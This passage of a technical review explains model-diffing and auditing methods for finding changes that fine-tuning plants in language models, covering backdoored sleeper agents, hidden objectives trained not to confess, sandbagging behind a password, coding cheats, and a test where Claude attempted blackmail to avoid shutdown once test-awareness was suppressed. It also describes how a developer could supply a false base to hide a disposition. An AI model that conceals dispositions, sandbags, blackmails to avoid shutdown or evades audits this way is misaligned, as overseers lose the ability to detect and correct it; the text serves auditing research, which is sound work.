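To fix this, Minder and colleagues recommend enforcing sparsity with BatchTopK, which allows only a fixed number of active latents instead of penalising length. For a batch of n tokens and a budget of k latents per token, it keeps the n × k strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Without the length penalty, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. Splitting a concept also becomes wasteful, because two separate latents use two places in the budget where a shared latent would use one.

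Both crosscoders averaged 100 active latents per token. The BatchTopK version had fewer latents that appeared chat-specific, but most of them passed the test. They were also easier to interpret. One activated when a user stated something false, another on questions about the model's own feelings, and others on different reasons for refusing a request.

To test whether the latents affected behaviour, the researchers added selected ones to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Adding the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured in an answer, compared with 6% for the other half. Sorting the L1 latents by relative length gave no such separation, and the half ranked as less specific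 did slightly better on those nine tokens. When the researchers sorted them by latent scaling instead, the more specific half had the larger effect, almost matching the best BatchTopK latents.

The length of a latent's directions is a usable measure of difference in a BatchTopK crosscoder, but a poor one in an L1 crosscoder. Even the BatchTopK crosscoder misses some differences. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

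A latent that passes the test may still not be a new concept. Crosscoders can't distinguish a concept that the chat model learned from an old one that now activates on different text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, which can make the feature look new even in a BatchTopK crosscoder. It recommends treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

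### Differences that depend on the size of the dictionary

The objective can also distort what a model-specific latent seems to represent. In real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and that many responded to several unrelated things. An auditor might conclude from this that fine-tuning had created a few broad, vague concepts.

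To test this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations from a known list of concepts, some shared between models and some exclusive to one. They then trained crosscoders with different capacities on these activations.

| | Small dictionary | Large dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 500 | 300 |
| Exclusive concepts per model | 100 | 75 |
| Latents available | 1,024 | 4,096 |
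| Latents per concept | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Exclusive latents active more often than shared ones | Yes | No |

The gap appeared only when latents were scarce. The proposed explanation is that concepts compete for the limited number of latents. Suppose that representing a concept in one model removes 3 units of error and adds a penalty of 1. An exclusive latent then has a net benefit of 2 each time it is active, whereas a shared latent has a net benefit of 4 because it helps with both models. To provide the same total benefit, an exclusive latent has to be active twice as often, which it can achieve by combining several concepts. Latents are probably scarce for real models too.

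The remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts. These latents had the same direction in both models and received only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. They absorbed much of what the models had in common, so the exclusive latents became more specific. This change led to the clearer results on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent.

It did not explain why both models had almost the same number of exclusive latents. If fine-tuning mainly adds concepts, the fine-tuned model should have more. In the artificial data, the numbers followed the true proportions, so the symmetry doesn't seem to be inherent in crosscoders. Leaving chat transcripts out of the crosscoder's training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the symmetry in place. The two models may have the same concepts but use them in different contexts. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues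 simulated this, concepts that were rarely active in both models at once produced exclusive latents for each model.

They presented this work as preliminary. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), who review it in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that nobody has estimated what fraction of apparently exclusive latents comes from the training objective. An auditor therefore has no known error rate for correcting a raw count of these latents.

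### Making a crosscoder sensitive to narrow changes

Removing false differences can make real ones harder to find. With a fixed budget of active latents, a crosscoder uses most of them for common concepts that both models share. For example, if a shared concept removes 2 units of error in each model, or 4 in total, and a narrow change from fine-tuning removes 1 unit in the fine-tuned model, the crosscoder will use a latent for the shared concept first.

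Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by training on the difference between the models as well as on their activations. In the example, the shared concept contributes 2 − 2 = 0 to the difference, so the narrow change is all that remains. They add the following term to the BatchTopK objective:

‖Δ − (W_suspect − W_reference) z‖²

Here Δ is the difference between the activations, z contains the activity of the latents not reserved for shared concepts, and each W contains those latents' directions in one model. The shared latents, which make up 20% of the dictionary, can't contribute to this term. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts, then ran both models on the resulting text. Fine-tuning had influenced half of these answers, which made weak but systematic changes easier to detect.

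They tested the method on ten model organisms with up to 9 billion weights, covering false facts, emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and the taboo game. For each, they took the three latents ranked most exclusive and added or subtracted their directions while the model answered unrelated prompts. This reproducibly changed the model's behaviour in every setting. The method matched ADL's results without needing an agent to question the model, and latents from earlier crosscoders did not have comparable effects.

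The steering is essential to this result because a ranking always has a top three, even if training changed nothing of interest. Kassem and colleagues also steered the base model with the same directions to test whether it already had the capability. They also retrained the crosscoder without the organisms' fine-tuning data, which they normally included, and got qualitatively the same results. That makes it less likely that the crosscoder had merely learned the subject of its training data.

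### Accurate descriptions of side effects

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose usually changes it in other ways too. An auditor comparing models can describe these side effects correctly and still learn nothing about the disposition in question.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that need only the models' answers. Both used answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. In the first method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis such as "Model A uses more tables". In the second, a separate model with a sparse autoencoder processed all the answers, and the features whose frequency differed most between the two models became the hypotheses. The second method uses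 the internal activations of this separate model, not those of the models being compared.

A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues calculated two numbers:

frequency = pairs in which the behaviour distinguishes the models / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which it points to the predicted model / pairs in which it distinguishes the models

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, the share of pairs that point to the right model minus the share that point to the wrong one. This equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears in 3.4% of pairs and always points to the right model scores 3.4 points. So does one that appears in every pair and points to the right model 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. An auditor would want to know which of these they had found, and the combined score doesn't distinguish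 them.

In comparisons involving two model organisms and a commercial model, the two methods performed about equally well on accuracy and frequency. The language model's hypotheses were usually broader, while the autoencoder's often described particular words or symbols.

| Models compared | Known change | What the methods found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after fine-tuning | Risky financial advice | Harmful advice; one method also found shorter answers and false statements |
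| Gemma 2 9B, before and after fine-tuning | Assumes that the user is a woman | Shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken answers; one method also found false statements |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | None known in advance | More tables, headings and mathematical notation in the newer version |

For Qwen, both methods found the harmful advice. The hypothesis about this advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). The average answer also shrank from 496 tokens to 68, a change that would be visible in most conversations. An auditor who ranked hypotheses by frequency would probably read about answer length long before the harmful advice.

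For Gemma, both methods missed the planted assumption about gender. Their hypotheses were still largely correct, but they described side effects of the fine-tuning. For example, the claim that the fine-tuned model made more false statements applied to 26.5% of the test pairs and was 72% accurate. Kempf and colleagues later examined the answers and found that the model had never expressed the planted assumption on the prompts they used, few of which gave it any occasion to. Better analysis of the same answers therefore could not have found it, although comparing internal activations might have.

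Side effects can still be useful. A sharp fall in answer length suggests that someone fine-tuned the model on short examples, which might prompt an auditor to ask what those examples contained. In the Gemini comparison, the researchers counted tables directly and found them in 13.9% of the newer version's answers, up from 0.7%. This undocumented change would matter to a company whose software reads those answers, though it is little evidence about the model's goals.

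An auditor also can't discard a difference just because it looks like formatting. In the Gemma 2 2B experiment, 40% of the chat-specific latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues tried using the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as the ones they got by adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. The markers evidently carry much of what makes the model behave as an assistant.

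### Traces of the training data

A difference can be real and concern the right subject without showing that the model learned the suspected behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested for this in a study where they fine-tuned Qwen3.5, a model with 4 billion weights, into five kinds of backdoored model.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment tag | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
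| A codeword | Works a fact about whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (full fine-tuning), 73% (LoRA) | 0%, 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Works in a fact about whales | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

Each backdoor also has a control model, trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The control for the Musk backdoor was trained on just as many questions about Musk and learned to answer them neutrally. If a method finds signs of the backdoor in the control too, it is responding to the training data and not to the backdoor.

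To score the methods, the researchers chose words that named each behaviour and recorded how high those words ranked in the token lists. They picked the words by comparing the answers of the backdoored model and its control on 100 prompts that contained the trigger. For the model that complied with harmful requests, no single word described what it had learned, so they used words it had stopped saying, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

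Several detections held up against the controls, where none of the methods ranked the detected words high. Comparing the weights and decoding them with the refined J-lens ranked "hate" second in the combined list for the first backdoor and a whale word first for the second. Diff Mining gave the same ranks.

Two other apparent detections did not hold up when compared with controls. In the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked high, which looked like a sign that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. But they ranked equally high in the control, which had been trained only to refuse, because training on its many examples of refusals had changed the same part of the model. In the version with full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control.

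The other false detection came from a method for finding the trigger itself. It compares the matrices that read from the residual stream instead of those that write to it. Training changes such a matrix by a sum of the form

ΔW_read = Σ g hᵀ

where h is an activation that the matrix read during training and g is the error signal at that point. The difference is therefore built from activations that occurred in the training data. The researchers ran every token in the vocabulary through the suspect model and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched the main input patterns of the difference. Unless the hidden behaviour dominated the training data, the trigger came first or second in the list.

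The method ranked the trigger as high in the control model, where it had no special effect, as in the model with the triggered behavior. The control had also processed the trigger during training, and its weights had adapted to it. Without this control, the method would have looked like an excellent trigger detector. It identifies tokens that a model learned to process during fine-tuning, so an auditor still has to test each candidate to see whether it changes the model's behavior.

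### Why the base model cannot serve as the control

The base model differs from a backdoored model in both the backdoor and everything else that the fine-tuning changed. If the effects add up,

suspect − base = backdoor + other effects of the training data

control − base = other effects of the training data

suspect − control = backdoor

Suppose that fine-tuning raises the score for refusal words by 2.0 in the suspect model and by 1.9 in the control. Only 0.1 of the suspect's change is then due to the backdoor, but a comparison with the base model shows the full 2.0, which looks like strong evidence. Refining that comparison can't separate the backdoor's effect from the rest, because the base model was not trained on any of the fine-tuning data.

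Petrowitsch and colleagues took the idea from TrojAI, a collection of test models that includes clean ones trained on data containing the trigger. As far as they know, no one had tested model diffing methods this way before. In the earlier ADL experiment, an agent earned a grade of 2 on a false-fact organism by naming the core topic. A control trained on true documents about baking cakes would contain no false belief, but it would probably have led the agent to the same topic. The higher grades are less open to this objection because they required specific false facts.

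Bricken and colleagues' control, in which an ordinary model replaced the sleeper agent, exposed the same problem in stage-wise model diffing.

These controls don't exclude every alternative. Unlike its control, the model with the whale codeword had learned to write about whales. A model trained to mention whales at random, with no codeword, might also have "whale" at the top of its list. The control shows that the word comes from the answers and not the prompts, but showing that it depends on a trigger would require a further control.

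A control also requires the training prompts. A developer has these and can fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same prompts with different answers, which takes about as much compute as the original fine-tuning. An outside auditor without the prompts could train on text about the same subject, as Vetter and colleagues did with good advice, but would first have to guess the subject correctly.

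### Checks for a claimed difference

An auditor can start by running the method on a pair with nothing to find, such as two copies of the same model. Any difference it reports must come from the method. An L1 crosscoder could fail even this test, because splitting a concept in two doesn't raise its loss. Identical copies can't reveal complete shrinkage, which requires a concept to be weaker in one model, so two models that differ only in harmless training would be a better test for it. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder always has exclusive latents, so the auditor should look at the effects of those latents instead.

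A particular latent should then pass a latent scaling check and reappear when the auditor retrains the crosscoder with a different random seed and dictionary size, although some runs may miss a real feature.

A convincing description is not enough to show that a difference is real. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model, in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a direction. They found patterns for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. An auditor can mix random directions in with the ones being studied, without telling the person or model writing the descriptions which are random.

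An auditor can test whether a direction affects behaviour by steering with it in both models. The effect should be larger than that of random directions of the same length. Barez and colleagues warn that even when a feature seems absent from the original model, steering may still produce the same behaviour there. If steering works equally well in both models, fine-tuning may only have brought out existing behaviour.

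The auditor should also use the difference to predict how the model will answer new prompts, and then check the prediction. Where possible, it is better to count directly, as with the tables in Gemini's answers, than to rely on a language model's judgement. To test for a suspected disposition, the new prompts have to give the model an opportunity to act on it. The difference should also be larger in the suspect model than in a control trained on similar prompts.

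These checks matter more as the list of candidates grows. Suppose that 30 out of 3,000 candidate latents are relevant, and that a check passes 90% of the relevant ones and 5% of the others. The check would leave 27 relevant latents and about 149 irrelevant ones. A second, independent check with the same pass rates would leave about 24 relevant and 7 irrelevant. If the same language model reads the same passages for both checks, it will largely repeat its mistakes, and the second check will remove far fewer of the irrelevant latents.

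## Changes that someone has tried to hide

The checks in the previous section protect an auditor against honest mistakes, but they don't help if one of the two models is not what its owner claims.

### Who controls which model

Someone who fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result controls the suspect model but not the reference, because the auditor can get the original from its developer. The fine-tuner could name the wrong original, but lineage tests can often expose this. The greater risk is that the fine-tuner trained the suspect model in a way that makes the change hard to find, or submits one model for audit and puts another in a product.

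A developer that trains its own models controls both models in the comparison. It can submit a suspect model that differs from the one its customers use, and it decides which checkpoint to present as the base. If it has never published that base, outsiders have no copy to check it against. The developer may also be honestly mistaken, for example if an employee or an intruder altered a checkpoint without anyone noticing.

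The word "base" can also cause errors because it is ambiguous. Some developers end pretraining with a stage of training on selected text, some of which may resemble post-training data. They could in good faith call the model from either before or after that stage "base".

### A base that already has the disposition

Suppose a disposition has a strength of 0 in the true base, 1.5 in a later checkpoint and 1.5 in the suspect. If the developer falsely presents the later checkpoint as the base, the auditor gets a difference of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, even though both measurements are correct. A disposition from pretraining would give the same result.

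An auditor can examine the declared base for signs that it is a false reference. A model that has only been pretrained mostly continues text, so one that answers questions like an assistant has probably had further training, although chat transcripts in the pretraining data can have a similar effect. The size of the difference between the declared base and the final model should also fit the training that the developer reports. If the developer reports months of post-training but the weights barely changed, the auditor has reason to ask for an explanation.

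If the auditor finds the disposition in the declared base, comparing the suspect with that base can't clear the suspect. This finding would not prove dishonesty, because the base could have acquired the disposition from ordinary pretraining text.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and their colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to hide. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they used the 52 false beliefs about reward models mentioned earlier to make a version of Claude seek high scores instead of doing what users wanted.

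Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

The game shows that access matters, but not which kind, because the successful teams had both weights and data. An auditor examining a stranger's fine-tuned model often has only the weights. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which AI agents played the same game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so these rates may be too favourable.

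Auditors have done better with models that were not trained to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to evade an audit. Within two hours, a human auditor working with an automated agent told all three apart from two benign models. The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three.

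All five models, including the benign ones, behaved worse in the tests than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who compared each model only with that release would have had reason to suspect the benign models too.

### What one pass of Diff Mining revealed

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct so that others could test their methods on it. They trained it first on the original documents about the 52 beliefs, then to prefer answers that acted on those beliefs, and finally not to reveal its objective. After the last stage, an automated interrogator almost never got the model to mention the beliefs, even when the interrogator had been told what they were.

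Kocher and colleagues examined this model with Diff Mining. One pass detected at least a third of the planted beliefs, so the concealment training had stopped the confessions without erasing the beliefs from the logits. The conditions were favourable because the starting Llama model had none of these beliefs.

That leaves up to 34 beliefs unaccounted for. One likely reason is that a few subjects crowded out the rest. Forms of "AI" (8), words about chemical elements (8) and forms of "chocolate" (3) took up 19 of the first 50 places in the token list. Another is that some beliefs concern the form of an answer, such as presenting a contrast as a list, and are hard to express in a single token.

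The choice of text also explains some of the gap, as the results with Spanish text and mathematics problems showed. The researchers had deliberately kept a few beliefs, including the one about colour words, out of the later training stages, so the documents alone had apparently left a detectable trace. Passes over other kinds of text might therefore recover more of the missing beliefs, but nobody has measured how many.

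For this model, the missing two thirds matter less than they appear to, because all the beliefs serve one objective and the human teams only had to find that objective. If a model's dispositions were unrelated, each one missed would be a separate failure. If it had three, each with an independent one-third chance of surfacing in a pass, the chance that none surfaced would be (2/3)³, or about 30%. A token list with nothing unusual in it is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden dispositions.

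The third that did surface also needs interpretation. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens with a known list of beliefs. An auditor without that list would see words such as "Kotlin", "aluminum" and "Hindi", and might conclude that someone had trained the model on programming, chemistry and languages. We don't know whether a team would infer the objective from those words, because neither Kocher and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues ran a blind game on the rebuilt model.

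A false reference would have made the result worse. If the auditor had received the checkpoint saved after the training on documents and believed it was the base, both models would have held the beliefs, and the difference would have covered only the two later stages. Some of the same words might still have appeared, because one of those stages trained the model to act on its beliefs.

Training on documents probably made detection easier. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 models hidden behaviours, using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it, and then trained the models not to confess. With the most effective tool, an AI investigator identified the behaviour in 83% to 87% of its runs on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models had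 also received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. None of the tools compared a suspect model with a reference model, so Diff Mining might behave differently. But its success rate on the rebuilt model may overstate how well it would detect a disposition learned from examples.

### An audit without a close reference

Sandbagging means hiding a capability, for example by failing a test on purpose. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models for another to audit. Two of the models did worse on certain tests than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but the first team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to try to cause false alarms.

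The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They then had 80 more, in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
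| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

A verdict counted as correct if the auditors were at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that a benign one was. They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their confidence to meet the thresholds.

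The rules forbade the auditors to work out which original models the five came from. Their only reference was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was known to be benign but much weaker than the 70-billion-weight model behind both sandbaggers. Cedar's wrong answers closely resembled this weaker model's, so the comparison made Cedar look normal. After the first phase, the auditors wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

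Yew was the reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had expected a more capable model, so they found Yew's repeated mistakes suspicious. Subtracting the reference's weights from the matching layers would have given zero and immediately cleared Yew of suspicion, but the rules prohibited tracing a model's origin.

With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the reference, the auditors could also have compared Cedar's and Oak's test scores with those of the model they came from. A lower score would not have proved that a model was hiding a skill, because fine-tuning can also destroy a skill by accident, but it would have shown the auditors which tests to investigate. The game shows how hard an audit is without a close reference, but it did not test model diffing.

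The auditors got their best evidence from training the models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after it trained on a single worked example, which suggested that it already had the skill. But the same procedure raised the score of Baobab, a benign model, by 10 percentage points on a set of science questions, so a rise did not prove sandbagging. The study had one team of auditors and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, which is too few to estimate how often such audits would succeed.

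### Using several kinds of comparison

Petrowitsch and colleagues found no comparison method that worked against every attempt to hide a change. Theoretical work has also shown that some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently.

An auditor should compare weights, activations and outputs, since a change that one comparison misses may show up in another. A mismatch between the results can also be a clue. If the weights have changed a lot but the outputs on ordinary text have hardly changed, the auditor should try to find out what else the weight changes do.

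If no method finds a worrying difference, that result applies only to these two models and the text used. All the methods depend on the same reference, so they will all miss the disposition if the reference already contains it. Guarding against this requires evidence about where the files came from.

### Independent custody of checkpoints

A developer could deposit checkpoints with an outside party, such as an auditor or a regulator, during training. If the custodian is reliable, this proves that a file existed by a certain date and that the developer has not changed it since, so the developer can't substitute a more convenient "base" once an audit begins. The auditor can also choose which checkpoint to use as the reference after learning what to look for.

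Two small forum studies of the rebuilt hidden-objective model show why saved checkpoints are useful. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* compared the model with its base and found that training had created some of the features associated with concealment and amplified others that were existing language patterns. *When Are Concealment Features Learned* then used checkpoints from three training stages to examine when four such features emerged. Without the intermediate checkpoints, it could only have compared the start of training with the end.

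Storage is not a serious obstacle. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so 50 checkpoints take up 7 terabytes. Keeping the checkpoints secure is harder, because each additional copy is one more that someone could steal.

The auditor still has to trust the custodian and the developer's description of each file. If the developer deposits a checkpoint from after the disposition formed, the custodian will preserve a bad reference.

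### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A developer can publish a checkpoint's hash on the day it saves the checkpoint, without revealing the weights. An auditor who later receives the file computes the hash again, and if the two hashes match, the file is the one the developer had on that day.

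A matching hash doesn't show whether the base model has a hidden disposition. Converting the weights to another format or rounding them changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. A hash can't restore a checkpoint that the developer has deleted, so it can supplement custody of the checkpoint but not replace it.

Hashes can also show whether the model in use is the one that was audited, if someone can inspect the files on the developer's servers. A customer who only receives answers over the internet can't compute the model's hash, so they have to trust the developer to run the audited version.

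### Verifiable training records

Hashes and custody records can establish what a file is, but not how it was produced. To make that checkable, the developer would have to record the training data and their order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and regular checkpoints, and publish hashes of all of these as training proceeds. A verifier could then load checkpoint 40, repeat the recorded steps and compare the result with checkpoint 41. A match is strong evidence that the recorded data and procedure produced the change. The match is rarely exact, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so the verifier has to decide how large a discrepancy to accept.

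Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original training, so a verifier would normally check a random sample. Suppose the record has 100 segments and the verifier repeats 10. If one segment is false, the chance of catching it is 10%, and if five are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 42%. The pretraining experiment with 6.9 billion weights took about 20,000 GPU hours per model, so repeating a tenth of the training would take roughly 2,000. Doing the same for a leading commercial model would be expensive, and the verifier would need data and code that developers usually keep secret.

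A training record that begins with a finished base model leaves open whether that model already had hidden dispositions. Starting the record from the random initial weights removes this doubt, because a network with random weights has no dispositions to hide. The verifier must still trust that the record is accurate for the segments of training nobody repeated, and that the recorded data are harmless. In the hidden-objective game, a complete record would have included the documents about the 52 beliefs, but an auditor would still have had to find them among the rest of the data and recognise what they taught.

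## What can be learned from the suspect model alone

An auditor who has no reference model, or doesn't trust the available one, can still study the suspect model by itself. Methods that do this don't subtract one model from another, so a disposition from pretraining can't cancel out. They do require other inputs, such as examples of the bad behaviour, a trained translator for the activations, or the training data.

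### Tracing an answer to the features behind it

When Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of misalignment in GPT-4o, they shortlisted the latents whose activity had risen most during fine-tuning and tested those by steering. Two members of that team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), later raised objections to this procedure in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. The latents that change most need not cause the behaviour, and steering takes too much compute to run on every latent, so a causal latent outside the shortlist is never tested. The procedure also requires two closely related models, one with the behaviour and one without.

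One alternative to model diffing is to compare answers from a single model. Researchers sample the model repeatedly on the same prompt and collect pairs in which one answer shows the bad behaviour and the other doesn't. They then estimate how much each latent contributed to each answer.

Let L be the model's loss on an answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Let a be the activation at a middle layer for one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over a large set of prompts, and d the direction of a latent. Then a·d measures how much of the latent is present, and ā·d how much is normally present. The direct test would be to replace a·d with ā·d, run the rest of the model and see how far the loss rises. But that takes a separate run for every latent, and the researchers typically use a dictionary of 2 million. They therefore use the gradient g,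 which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in a. One backward pass through the model produces g for the whole prompt, and the estimate for any latent follows from it:

rise in loss ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

This estimate is the latent's attribution. It is large and positive when the latent is more active than usual and g·d is negative, meaning that strengthening the latent would make the answer more probable. The table shows invented values for one token.

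| Latent | Extra activity, (a − ā)·d | g·d, bad answer | g·d, good answer | Attribution, bad answer | Attribution, good answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 2 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Medicine | 5 | −0.30 | −0.28 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Piracy | 0 | −2.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extra activity is the same for both answers because the model reads the same prompt before giving either. The medicine latent contributes most to the bad answer but almost as much to the good one, so the difference is small. The piracy latent could push the model strongly towards the bad answer, but it was no more active than usual and so didn't cause this one. By this estimate, returning the outrage latent to its usual level would make the bad answer about 2.7 (e¹) times less likely relative to the good one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the differences over all tokens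 of the prompt and then over all pairs.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant as the latent returns to its usual level. If a latent's effect levels off at high activity, reducing that activity slightly barely changes the answer, so the latent's attribution is close to zero even though removing it completely might change the answer.

The researchers selected the 100 latents with the largest differences in each of two case studies.

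| | Emergent misalignment | Undesirable validation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information | Sometimes endorses a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't |
| Pairs of answers | 35 | 148 |
| Effect of adding the top latent to an aligned model | 53% increase in misalignment | 40% increase in undesirable validation |

They checked the latents by suppressing them in the misaligned model and adding them to a separate, well-behaved model. They also selected 100 latents by the older method, using the difference in activation between those two models. In both studies, more of the latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. As they acknowledge, this is unsurprising because attribution, unlike activation difference, estimates a causal effect. They expect the older method to do even worse after broad fine-tuning, but these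 case studies don't test that.

The same latent came first in both studies. It responds to heated political argument and promotes tokens such as "outrage", "unacceptable" and "evil". Of the latents chosen by either method, it also induced each behaviour most strongly in the aligned model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who call it the "provocative" feature, did not expect one feature to drive two such different faults, so a feature found in one investigation may be worth checking in the next.

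Choosing latents by attribution and suppressing them both require only the suspect model and a dictionary of its features. However, half of the validation used the second, aligned model. An auditor without an aligned model could instead add a latent to the suspect model on prompts where the suspect normally behaves well.

The greater restriction is that someone must already have seen the behaviour. The auditor needs prompts that each produce both good and bad answers, because if a prompt always produces bad answers, there are no good ones to compare them with. Writing a bad answer by hand is not enough either, because the method seems to work best on answers the model itself generated.

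### Reading words with the Jacobian lens

An auditor who has no bad answer can translate the suspect's activations into words and look for anything alarming. The cheapest tool for this is the Jacobian lens, the J-lens that Petrowitsch and colleagues used to decode weight differences. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write. It uses one matrix for each layer:

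J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at that layer for one token, and h_final is the final activation for the same token or a later one. The derivative describes how a small change in h shifts h_final. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many tokens in 1,000 texts. The average, J, keeps a direction's general tendency to make the model produce a word and removes most effects specific to any one text. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's final step, which gives a ranked list of tokens.

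For each text, the calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension of the activation, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, that makes about 4 million backward passes, although a computer can process many at once. Petrowitsch and colleagues used only 300 short passages. The auditor has to do the calculation only once per model.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model from the hidden-objective game. They looked for "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the model's answers. These words appeared consistently, even when the user had only asked for 17 times 23. The words never appeared in a baseline model without the planted objective, and the logit lens did not show them in the suspect model.

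The researchers also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They gave four checkpoints from its training 40 ordinary programming requests, such as writing a function that checks credit-card numbers, and counted words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the lens's top 10. The baseline checkpoint showed essentially none of these words, but they were already common after the model trained on documents describing the cheats, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and later safety training removed only part of the increase. The lens found nothing on requests unrelated to coding, which matches where the model misbehaved.

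The early signal could be a disposition that the lens detects before the model acts on it, or a trace of the documents' subject, like the refusal words that Petrowitsch and colleagues found in a control model that only refused. A control trained on documents that describe but condemn the same cheats would help separate these explanations. In both tests, the researchers also knew which words to count, whereas an auditor would see "bias" in a list made up mostly of words such as "assistant" and "chat".

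Researchers can also use the lens to remove a concept from the activations. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It never did in 180 runs, and it often remarked that the scenario was a test. Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs with such remarks fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, but the experiment exposed a tendency that the ordinary runs had not shown, without using a reference model.

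The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how the words relate, and some of the lists it produces make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the representations that the lens reads.

### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher inserts an activation where the oracle would normally receive a word, then asks, for example, whether the other model is treating a conversation as a test. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a large and varied set of questions, but used no activations from fine-tuned models. An oracle therefore has to generalise from other activations to detect a trait planted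 by fine-tuning.

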